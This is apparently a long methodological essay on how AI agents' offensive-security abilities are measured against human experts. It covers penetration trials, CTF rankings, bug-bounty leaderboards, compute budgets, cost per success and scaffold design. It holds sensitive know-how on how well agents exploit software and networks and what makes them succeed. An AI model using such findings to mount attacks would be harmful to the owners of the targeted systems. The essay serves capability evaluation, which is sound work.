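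Evidence against such a claim is much easier to find. A model that beat 99% of professionals would lose to two or more out of ten only about 0.4% of the time. If a model did so in a fair trial, we should doubt the 99% claim. One loss in ten is much weaker evidence, since it would happen about 10% of the time.

All of this assumes random selection of participants, which Lin and colleagues did not use. People who accept a flat $2,000 to take part may be less busy, and perhaps less skilled, than those who decline. The calculation also treats the agent's score as fixed, though a second run might have produced a score of 70 or 110. To test a claim like Anthropic's, it would make more sense to recruit directly from the top of the profession. Beating 20 randomly chosen browser-exploitation specialists would show with 95% confidence that a model beats at least 86% of such specialists. That would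 be more relevant to the claim than beating hundreds of generalists.

### People can be under-elicited too

Evaluators often worry that a poor scaffold will hide what a model can do. A poor trial can similarly hide what people can do, making the model seem better by comparison.

A short trial favours whoever starts fastest, which is usually the agent. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, but the human experts in this trial had about ten hours, and according to Jones, only one of them worked more than eight. They submitted findings throughout, so they might well have found more in a second day.

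Flat pay removes another incentive. A bounty hunter who finds a critical flaw may earn thousands of dollars by working through the weekend to prove it, while a participant in this study would have received $2,000 whether or not they did extra work. Some people work hard out of pride or curiosity, but testers who want to measure the most that people can do shouldn't rely on that.

The network was also unfamiliar, and familiarity seems to matter. P1, who placed first, had done a good deal of reconnaissance from outside before receiving a virtual machine, and Lin and colleagues note that this sped up P1's work. The head start makes the human win less impressive as a comparison under equal conditions, but a serious attacker would also do this reconnaissance.

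The scoring probably lowered the human participants' totals as well. Their written instructions were to work as they normally would and give a client the best value, but the score rewarded technical complexity, which is not normal practice. P4 found 13 valid vulnerabilities and had the highest severity score, but confirmed most of them without exploiting them. If P4 had exploited all 13, its score would have been 153, far ahead of P1's 111.4. Some of those flaws may have been impossible to exploit in the time available, but a professional who knew the formula would surely have spent more time trying.

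The human participants worked alone, while ARTEMIS had almost three helpers running at a time on average. One participant noted a suspicious directory server in the scan results and planned to come back to it, but never did. A colleague might have checked it for them. ARTEMIS immediately gave the same kind of lead to a helper.

Lin and colleagues don't say whether the human participants could use AI tools. If they couldn't, the trial put them at a disadvantage, because experts normally have these tools. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said in The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025) that nearly all human hackers now use AI. If the participants did use AI tools, the human score partly reflects the work of a model.

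### An expert alone, a team, or an expert using a model

The right comparison depends on the decision someone has to make. An expert working without AI is the natural comparison for the claim that a model surpasses humans, but few employers would have to choose between the two. Suppose an expert finds 10 bugs in a week, a model finds 12, and the expert using the model finds 20 (these numbers are invented). The model has surpassed the expert, but the company should still hire her, because she and the model together find eight more bugs than the model alone. If the two together found only 12, she would be adding nothing. Testing the expert and the model separately can't distinguish these cases.

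A company that normally hires a team should compare the model with a team. Judging by the titles of the findings, P1's 13 and P4's 13 hardly overlap, so together they would have had about 25, compared with the agent's nine. However, several agent runs might also find different things, and matching the budgets of people and models is also difficult.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared human-only teams with teams using AI agents under human oversight. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), the analysis covered the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking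 team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

AI is therefore far ahead, somewhat ahead or slightly behind, depending on which teams you compare. None of these figures isolates what the model contributed. People who can connect an agent to a hacking platform are probably better hackers than the average entrant, which would inflate the 3.2. The comparison of the two best teams favors humans, because there were eight times as many human teams and so more chances of an exceptional one. The top 5% of AI teams is also a small sample of six.

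Experts working without AI may soon be hard to find in such contests. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. Help Net Security points out that this doesn't show the agents caused the higher rankings, as the strongest teams may have adopted agents earlier. DEF CON, which hosts one of the most prestigious hacking contests, penalised teams in its 2026 qualifier for solving tasks with AI alone but allowed unrestricted use of AI in the final, according to 이, in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. Any human team ranked in that final therefore had access to AI.

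### Claude in live competitions

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025, two in network defence and five CTFs. Live contests have new puzzles, so memorised answers are much less of a problem than on old benchmarks. The CTF results varied with who else was competing:

| Competition | Intended entrants | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | High-school students | 297th of 10,460 teams, 32 of 41 tasks |
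| Hack The Box AI vs Human | Security enthusiasts and AI teams | 30th of 161 teams, 19 of 20 tasks |
| Airbnb | Invited teams from technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams, 15 of 30 tasks |
| PlaidCTF | Strong CTF teams | No tasks solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | Many of the best CTF teams | No tasks solved |

Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reported that Claude was outperforming nearly all of its human competitors in "basic hacking competitions". That description was fair, but only with the qualifier "basic". Anthropic itself wrote that Claude often finished in the top 25% but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest tasks.

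A percentile among registrants depends heavily on who registers. Claude placed in the top 3% of all teams in PicoCTF, but in the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one task. We can infer little from either figure about how Claude compares with experts. If 400 of the teams had been made up of professionals, and 290 of those had finished ahead of Claude, it would still have been in the top 3% overall while losing to nearly three quarters of the professionals. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two tournaments by Palisade Research, another AI safety group, in which agents beat most of their human rivals, a result that also depends on who entered.

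Claude's rank in the Hack The Box contest partly reflected a late start, because the Anthropic researcher responsible started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that with an on-time start, Claude would have finished 22nd instead of 30th, and first instead of fourth among the eight AI teams. In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and dropped to 39th. If the contest had lasted only an hour, Claude would have looked like one of the best competitors, which is a further reason to be careful with short trials.

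These results come from 2025 models and are out of date as a guide to current ability. In July 2026, an AI entrant placed 18th in the general division of the final of CODEGATE, an international hacking contest in Seoul, as 유 reported in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026). A middling or low rank among finalists may be more impressive than a high rank among students, but this result covers only one entrant in one contest.

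### XBOW on HackerOne's leaderboard

XBOW, an AI agent from a start-up of the same name, searches websites for vulnerabilities. In June 2025 it reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. In August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it had also topped the global leaderboards, "proving AI can match human-level security research".

HackerOne ranks participants by reputation points, which depend on both the number and the importance of the bugs they report, so a participant can reach the top by reporting many ordinary bugs. For example, if a severe bug were worth 50 points and a moderate one 15, a hunter who reported 60 moderate bugs would earn 900 points, while one who reported 10 severe bugs would earn 500. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Prins said that XBOW's record resembled that of hunters who make a living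 from many small bugs. In his view, such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact.

The company's own figures mostly support him. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports nearly 1,060 submissions. Programme owners had fixed 130 and accepted another 303, and 158 were still waiting for a decision. Of the rest, 208 were duplicates and 245 were classed as informative or not applicable, though many of the informative ones described kinds of flaw that the programme's rules excluded. Over 90 days, owners rated 54 of XBOW's submissions critical, 242 high and 589 (two thirds) medium or low. XBOW could therefore find serious flaws, but the leaderboard can't show whether it found them more often than an expert would have on the same websites.

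XBOW's staff also did some of the work. They helped to interpret the rules of each bounty programme, built a system for choosing promising targets and, as HackerOne required, reviewed every report before submission. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that agents like XBOW tend to find flaws that are easy to test for and confirm automatically. An expert who specialises in subtle business-logic flaws might rank far below XBOW on volume without being worse at her work.

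The leaderboard also doesn't account for costs. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the company had so far earned less in bounties than the agent cost to run. A self-employed hunter can't work at a loss for long, but XBOW had just raised $75 million from investors. HackerOne has since split its leaderboards to rank companies separately from individuals.

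## How the compute budget changes the result

XBOW could run at a loss because its investors paid for the attempts. Testers also set a model's budget, usually as a limit on tokens, hours, dollars or turns (rounds of reasoning and tool use). A model that fails at one limit may succeed at a higher one, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

### One longer attempt or more attempts

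A tester can use extra compute by letting the agent run longer on one attempt or by giving it more attempts. In a longer attempt, the agent can build on what it has learned, notice a mistake and try another route. A new attempt starts from nothing, which helps if the agent settled on a wrong idea early in the previous one.

For repeated attempts, testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

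pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of exploiting a certain bug in one run. Its chance of at least one success is about 86% over 1,000 independent runs (1 − 0.998^1000), but about 2% over ten. A developer with the compute budget for 1,000 runs could therefore truthfully say that the model can exploit the bug, while a tester limited to ten would almost certainly report that it failed.

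The formula works for one task at a time, but it can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many tasks. If a model solves five tasks 40% of the time and five others never, its average success rate is 20%. With that average, the formula predicts that ten attempts per task would solve 89% of the tasks. The model would actually solve about half, because more attempts don't help with tasks it can't do.

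Someone also has to identify the successful attempt. This is easy when a sanitizer confirms a memory error, but a thousand searches for logic bugs might produce one real finding among hundreds of plausible false ones. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) cites experiments in which common methods for picking the right answer without an automatic check stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

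One long attempt may do better or worse than several short ones with the same total compute, depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long on five benchmarks. On a set of academic questions, the ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On tasks where the agent works step by step with tools, as it does in hacking, the gains were only three to six percentage points, and they appeared only when the total budget was in the millions of tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and a few did worse. None of the benchmarks covered security, but the results suggest that recent models lose little there by using the whole budget on one long attempt.

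### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, testers had a reasonable case for small budgets. Many agents lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so a higher limit mostly raised the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with Irregular that challenged this practice. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

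Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that those tasks were beyond every model in the experiment. The extra compute was not very expensive, since AISI's runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

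AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Each additional point therefore costs more than the last. For example, if each doubling adds four points and a model solves 50% of tasks at $10 a run, reaching 70% takes five doublings, or $320 a run. The pattern can't continue forever because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

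Testers can run an agent once with a 50-million-token limit, record when it succeeds, and use that to work out the result at any smaller budget. For example, a run that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a 10-million budget and a success at a 20-million one. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the smaller limit. METR points out that an agent, like a person, might choose a different strategy if it knew how much time it had.

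AISI and Irregular acknowledged that they had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely. They also could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

### Which tasks and models benefit

McFadyen and colleagues examined the effect of the compute budget across seven benchmarks and 12 models. For security, they reused AISI's results from two tests. Ten models attempted 71 CTFs, with five attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with 100 million tokens. All ten models were still improving on the CTFs when they reached the limit, though the team counted a gain of as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as "still improving".

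On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped, probably because it could not do the later steps, and Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of them. No model that AISI tested completed this network with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a limit of 20 million would have produced no completed runs, even by Mythos Preview, though each model would still have had credit for the steps it finished.

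The results outside security were mixed. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on difficult mathematics problems, but raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points on a medical benchmark. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. In AISI's security tests, the scaffold told the model whether it had completed the task. That is realistic for an attacker who can see that she controls a machine, but less so for a researcher who suspects a logic bug.

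Some security results improve little or not at all with more compute. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an anonymised "Model E" gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger token budget.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that on the same benchmark, most of GPT-5.5's successes came well below the cost limit, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, kept improving as spending rose. A tester therefore has to measure how each model's success rate changes with spending.

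### Longer horizons and a steeper trend

A fixed token budget makes time horizons look shorter, because agents run out of tokens on long tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use rose steadily with human time. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, though individual tasks varied a good deal.

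In July AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Lyptus Research found a similar effect with its own tasks. According to The Decoder, the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

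The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 2-hour one. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so 14 hours is outside the range AISI tested. AISI also used a penalised fit, a method that discourages extreme values when a model has few failures, and the size of the penalty probably affects the estimate. The evidence supports the direction of the change much better than the exact figure.

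A larger budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from it. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The same models and tasks could therefore produce a forecast that the horizon will grow about 24-fold in a year, if it doubles every 80 days, or nearly 160-fold, if it doubles every 50.

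Progress was less even than these trends suggest. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

The Zero Energy results show how much a token limit could still matter at the end of 2026. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least six of its 12 successful runs used that many or more. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million tokens and the model had worked in the same way, it would have scored at most 6 out of 12.

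### Cost per success

A 1% success rate may be good enough for an attacker who can try again for a dollar. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. This gives the average cost of a success, which equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate.

Here is an invented example of one model on one task, with three limits on each run:

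| Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success | Chance of at least one success for $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | $40 | 64% (20 runs) |
| $10 | 30% | $33 | 76% (4 runs) |
| $40 | 50% | $80 | 50% (1 run) |

The $40 run has the highest success rate, but four $10 runs are a better use of the same money. Runs that are too short end before the agent makes much progress, while runs that are too long spend money on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks, where the cost per success first fell as they raised the budget, then rose.

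The extra tasks solved with a larger budget can be expensive even when the average cost per solved task looks reasonable. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of tasks with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, at an average of $1.03 per solved task. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86.4%, at an average of $1.45. The average rose by 42 cents, but each additional solved task cost about $4.60.

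Irregular gives an example in which a model succeeded at a network attack in 4.16% of runs. A successful run cost $7.15, but the cost per success was $965 when failed runs were included, because those runs used their whole budget. Quoting $7.15 as the cost of the attack leaves out the failed runs, which is the same mistake as quoting $50 for the OpenBSD flaw.

Cost per success is also very uncertain when successes are rare. A success rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 runs. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000. Irregular argues that a cost of a few hundred dollars means a task is "practically solved", but a single success could be luck, so it can't establish that.

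If a model never succeeds, testers should report how much they spent before giving up. Two failures are almost no evidence about the success rate, and even a hundred failures at $10 each are compatible with a rate of 3%, or one success for every $333 spent.

Models can rank differently depending on whether their budgets are set in tokens or dollars. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy about 71 DeepSeek runs, but the extra runs would help only on tasks that DeepSeek can sometimes solve. Prices also change quickly, so a result stays useful for longer if the tester reports both tokens and dollars.

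Irregular accepts that its measure suits only attackers who can tolerate failed attempts, such as a criminal group that scans thousands of websites. For a spy with one chance to get in unnoticed, the success rate of a single attempt matters more.

### Matching the budgets of people and models

In a comparison with people, the tester has to choose the human budget as well. She can match the two sides by hours, match them by money, or leave them unmatched and let the model run until its curve flattens. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and an agent costs $10 an hour, and both search the same program (the numbers are invented):

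| Rule | Expert | Agent | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours each | 8 bugs | 6 bugs | Expert |
| $2,000 each | 8 bugs | 9 bugs | Agent |
| Expert has $2,000, agent runs until its curve flattens at $20,000 | 8 bugs | 11 bugs | Agent |
| $20,000 each | 15 bugs | 11 bugs | Expert |

Giving the model and the human expert the same time limit, such as 20 hours, shows which would get further before a deadline, but it limits the model only weakly because a tester can run a hundred copies at once. Giving them the same amount of money shows which offers a buyer more for that sum, but the result changes whenever token prices or salaries do. Running the agent until its performance levels off shows roughly the most it can do in that setup, but not whether it would beat the expert with equal resources.

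The expert's lead returns at $20,000 because her results keep improving after the agent's have levelled off. METR considers it typical of most current tasks for agents to be ahead at low spending and people at high spending. It describes a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget, given equally to both, at which the agent still does at least as well as the person. In the example, the horizon is between $2,000 and $20,000. If an agent is ahead at every budget, there is no such limit, and METR suggests comparing what each side spends to reach the same score.

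In the university trial where the ARTEMIS agent beat nine of ten professionals, both sides had about ten hours each. The best agent also cost almost the same per hour as a professional, so their budgets were nearly equal too. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, less than a third of the human rate. It ranked in the middle, but might have done better if the researchers had spent the difference on more runs.

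For Zero Energy, the result could depend on which rule sets the human expert's time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, which would pay for an hour and 41 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. That is very little time to break into a hardened network. An expert given the 15.4 hours that the run took would have a better chance, and one given a month would have a better chance still.

### Judging danger and claiming superiority

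Testers who want to know how dangerous a model might be have good reason to draw out as much of its ability as they can. A government that underestimates a model may leave networks unprotected. Attackers choose their own budgets, and compute that is expensive today may be cheap in a year, so an evaluator who matches the model's budget to one expert's salary sets a limit that attackers don't have to follow.

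The "maximum" compute budget in a test is often just the most the tester was willing to pay for. If the model's score is still rising at that budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define the smallest informative budget for a test by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its compute increases. Testers should also report results at low budgets, because a model that succeeds for $20 puts an attack within reach of many more people than one that needs $200,000. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar case for measuring performance at both low and high budgets.

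A claim that a model surpasses experts is about the experts' performance as well as the model's. If a model with a $20,000 compute budget beats a person who had ten hours, the difference in resources may explain the result. The tester should therefore match their resources and try as hard to get the best performance from the people as from the model.

The model and the human experts should get the same number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a puzzle 10% of the time and a randomly chosen expert solves it 40% of the time. With five independent attempts, the model's chance rises to 41%, and a company might announce that it has caught up with the experts, even though the 40% figure is for one expert trying once. If five experts worked separately, the chance that at least one of them solved it would be 92%.

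Comparing experts and a model at one matched budget can still mislead, because whichever side is ahead may fall behind at a larger one. Testers could measure the same experts after 10 hours and again after another 30, and measure the model after spending the equivalent sums on it. They should tell both sides the limits in advance, as METR recommends, because someone with a week will plan differently from someone with a day. If the experts gained much more from the extra 30 hours than the model did from the extra money, anyone claiming that the model is better based on the first 10 hours would need to state that limit.

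## How scaffolds, hints and scoring change the result

Two testers who give the same model the same budget can report very different scores. One may have built a better scaffold, told the model where to look, or counted a shortcut as a success. Any of these choices can change whether the model appears to beat a human expert.

### One model in different scaffolds

AgentFlow is a program that designs scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses. According to Vaughan's *Automated Harness Synthesis* (2026), Liu and colleagues built it at two University of California campuses and the security company Fuzzland. Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains that AgentFlow describes a scaffold as a graph that sets each agent's role, prompt and tools, which agents pass information to which others, and when an agent should try again. AgentFlow runs the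 scaffold and collects feedback, such as which lines of the target program ran and what a sanitizer reported. It uses this feedback to diagnose failures, then changes the scaffold and runs it again.

Liu and colleagues kept Claude Opus 4.6 as the model and used AgentFlow to revise the scaffold on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, most of which aren't about security. The score rose from 35.2% to 84.3%. Early repairs to tools and coordination added 28.8 points. Specialist agents and better rules for retrying added 15.8, and running several copies and merging their work added the last 4.5.

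The team also repeated the search with some kinds of change forbidden. The final score was 32.5 points lower without changes to prompts, 12.4 points lower without changes to tools, and 7.9 points lower without changes to the structure. These losses total 52.8 points, more than the 49.1 gained by the full search, so they can't be separate shares of the improvement. A new tool, for example, may help only once the prompt explains when to use it.

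AgentFlow appears to have used the same tasks to revise the scaffold and to measure it, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which gains from this kind of search largely disappeared on new tasks.

The choice between good scaffolds also matters less than the most quoted figures suggest. The ten best scaffolds for Opus 4.6 scored between 65.6% and 84.3% on this benchmark, according to Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, while Aktagon reports scores between 20% and 80% for three systems running the same model. AgentFlow leads second place by less than three tasks, which is too few to say which is better.

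AgentFlow searched Chrome using 192 parallel agents running Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and found ten zero-days, two of them critical. A model outside the small group of restricted ones can therefore find serious bugs in a major browser. The result doesn't show how much the scaffold helped, which would require running Kimi K2.5 in a plain scaffold on the same code. gianfree (2026), in *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses For Vulnerability Discovery*, also points out that the paper gives no cost per bug and no comparison with human auditors.

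### What each part contributes

A model can fail at a task it has the skill to do if it lacks the right tool or its scaffold is faulty. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) describes an automated search that found 122 bugs in the scaffolds of widely used agents, including 88 that nobody had reported before. A tester who doesn't notice such a bug will record its effects as a limit of the model.

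Memory matters because a large program can produce megabytes of output, more than a model can hold at once. A scaffold can summarise earlier work, as ARTEMIS did, but the summary may omit a detail that matters later. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents reuse experience from earlier work. AgentFlow's tests don't isolate the effect of memory. The best evidence is still the university trial, where GPT-5 did best in the scaffold that could keep working longest.

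Dividing the code, as Anthropic did when it gave each agent a different file, helps the model look in the right place. *Ulysses* (2026) tested how much knowing the location of a vulnerability helps. Its agent exploited vulnerabilities in four of 25 web applications without the locations, and in ten when the researchers provided them. Searching was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed on the other 15 applications when it knew where the vulnerabilities were.

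*VulAgent* (2025) presents a system in which each helper agent specialises in one class of vulnerability. The system combines the helpers' reports into hypotheses, then checks each hypothesis against the rest of the program. Using more agents doesn't always give better results. Ceka and colleagues compared several detectors that all used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 435 pairs of functions, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A detector gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the repaired one. Three systems with several agents got 22, 44 and 81 pairs right, while a single agent with well-chosen instructions got 103.

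Those instructions came from an automatic search much like AgentFlow's, and they changed GPT-4o's results in an instructive way:

| GPT-4o on 435 pairs | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs right | 74 | 103 |
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 252 | 186 |
| Repaired functions wrongly flagged | 234 | 144 |

The revised instructions avoided 90 false alarms but missed 66 vulnerabilities that the original ones had caught. Adding a separate checker to a scaffold involves the same trade-off, since a stricter checker rejects more good reports along with the bad ones. A maintainer with little time would probably prefer the revised instructions, while an attacker who can test every report automatically would prefer the original ones.

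Neither version did well, considering that tossing a coin for each function would get about 109 pairs right. The instructions that the search developed using Opus 4.6 raised the score of a newer model, Claude Opus 5, by 14.7 percentage points, from roughly 21% of pairs to roughly 36%. These figures probably understate what the same models can do in a full scaffold, because the agent saw one function at a time and some bugs are visible only with the surrounding code.

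### More reliable or more able

A better scaffold can help a model succeed more often on tasks it already solved occasionally, or it can let the model solve tasks it never solved before. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between these effects. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated them by running the same tasks many times in an original and an optimised scaffold. They didn't test security tasks, but the method would work for those too.

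On 100 legal classification tasks, an optimised scaffold raised a small model's single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from tasks the model could already solve in some attempts. Over 64 attempts, the model solved 53 tasks at least once with the original scaffold and 56 with the optimised one, gaining seven tasks and losing four. A larger model with the original scaffold was 16 points behind the small model with the optimised scaffold on single attempts, but over 64 attempts it solved 60 tasks to the small model's 56. A tester who looked only at single attempts would have concluded that a good scaffold had made up for the model's smaller size.

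The scaffold let the model solve new tasks when it changed what information the model could reach. On one question about a film, the original scaffold repeated its first search and never reached the page it needed in 128 attempts. The optimised version searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Security agents also gather information as they work, so a scaffold may extend their abilities more than it did on the legal tasks. On the hardest questions, though, the optimised scaffolds added little coverage, and a larger model still did better.

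### Inviting outsiders to build the agents

A single evaluator can easily miss abilities that a better scaffold would reveal. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, by Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, gives two examples. Meta had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory-safety task, and Google's Project Zero raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. Another team spent five weeks on a CTF benchmark and reached 92%, where the best published result had been 40%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that outside groups using scaffolds have reportedly found more cyber ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

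Petrov and Volkov's solution was to let outside teams compete. In March 2025 they ran an AI track at two Hack The Box contests, with $7,500 in prizes. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles, which agents could solve without connecting to another machine. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 puzzles of many kinds. Three of the agents entered both:

| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
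|---|---|---|
| CAI, from a start-up | 19 of 20, 20th place | 20 of 62, 859th place |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 of 20, 21st place | 5 of 62, 2,496th place |
| Palisade's own React&Plan agent | 14 of 20, 66th place | 2 of 62, 3,199th place |

CAI finished 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge. In the larger contest, it was in the top 10% of more than 8,000 teams and the top 21% of those that solved at least one. The best human teams in the first contest kept pace with the agents. Some of their members were professional CTF players who already knew the standard techniques.

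A single evaluator might have underestimated what AI could do. Palisade had used the agent React&Plan to choose the difficulty of the puzzles, aiming for a success rate of about 50%. If React&Plan had been the only AI agent in the contest, it would have placed about 60th, and Palisade would have reported that AI could solve 14 of the 20 puzzles. Outside teams showed that AI could solve at least 19.

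Palisade's Claude Code agent matched CAI on the first set of puzzles but fell far behind on the second. This was because about two thirds of the new puzzles required interacting with other machines, which Palisade hadn't designed the agent to do. Anyone who saw only the second score might have wrongly concluded that the model was poor at hacking.

An open contest can still miss many agents. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none took part, though CAI's developers asked to join without an invitation. Only two teams entered agents in Cyber Apocalypse. The best AI result is also the best of several scaffolds, which is appropriate for judging danger but gives AI an advantage in a comparison with a typical human team.

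CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold. Another entrant, who spent 17 hours on his, also solved 19 puzzles, so the contest was too easy to show what the extra work had added. When security specialists build the scaffold, part of the score reflects their knowledge, and the claim that "the model beat the experts" omits their contribution.

### Small models and Mythos Preview's bugs

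If scaffolds matter this much, a cheaper model in a good scaffold might have found the bugs that Anthropic used to present Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Fort tested part of this idea in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. He asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess functions containing two of these bugs, in a single exchange and without tools.

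All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters (numbers learned in training) at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully, another came close, and one labelled the code secure. These results agree fairly well with Anthropic's account of the two flaws.

Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He acknowledged the main limitation, which is that the tests didn't show that these models could find and exploit the bugs on their own, but argued that a good scaffold would isolate the relevant code anyway.

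Critics replied that isolating the code is most of the job. In the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared searching the isolated code to looking for a needle in two pieces of straw instead of a haystack. Fort had also told the models what the FreeBSD function did and which value came from the network, so they knew where an attacker could interfere. Mythos Preview had to find the function first. The flaw went unreported for 17 years, though an expert given the same few lines might well have spotted it too.

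A model that searches a whole program also has to recognise sound code. After a reader raised this point, Fort gave six of the models both the vulnerable and the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. Most of the others would have reported a bug in Fort's first test even if the function had already been repaired.

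A high rate of false alarms is far more damaging in a whole program than in a test of one function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are vulnerable, and a model flags all ten:

| Share of sound functions flagged | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | About 6,700 | 0.1% |
| 1% | About 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 50% |

The first row uses the rate from Fort's test, which is probably too pessimistic because repaired functions closely resemble vulnerable ones and most functions in a program don't. But even a model that wrongly flagged only 1% of sound functions would give reviewers ten false reports for every real one. Fort agreed that false alarms would overwhelm maintainers, and took this as more evidence that the system around the model is essential.

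AISLE answered the objection about isolated code with a simple scanner that searches an entire codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw with the smallest of the models. It also found new bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The new bugs are better evidence because AISLE already knew about the old one when it ran the test. Together with the ten bugs that Kimi K2.5 found in Chrome, they make it hard to argue that only a restricted frontier model can find serious flaws in important software.

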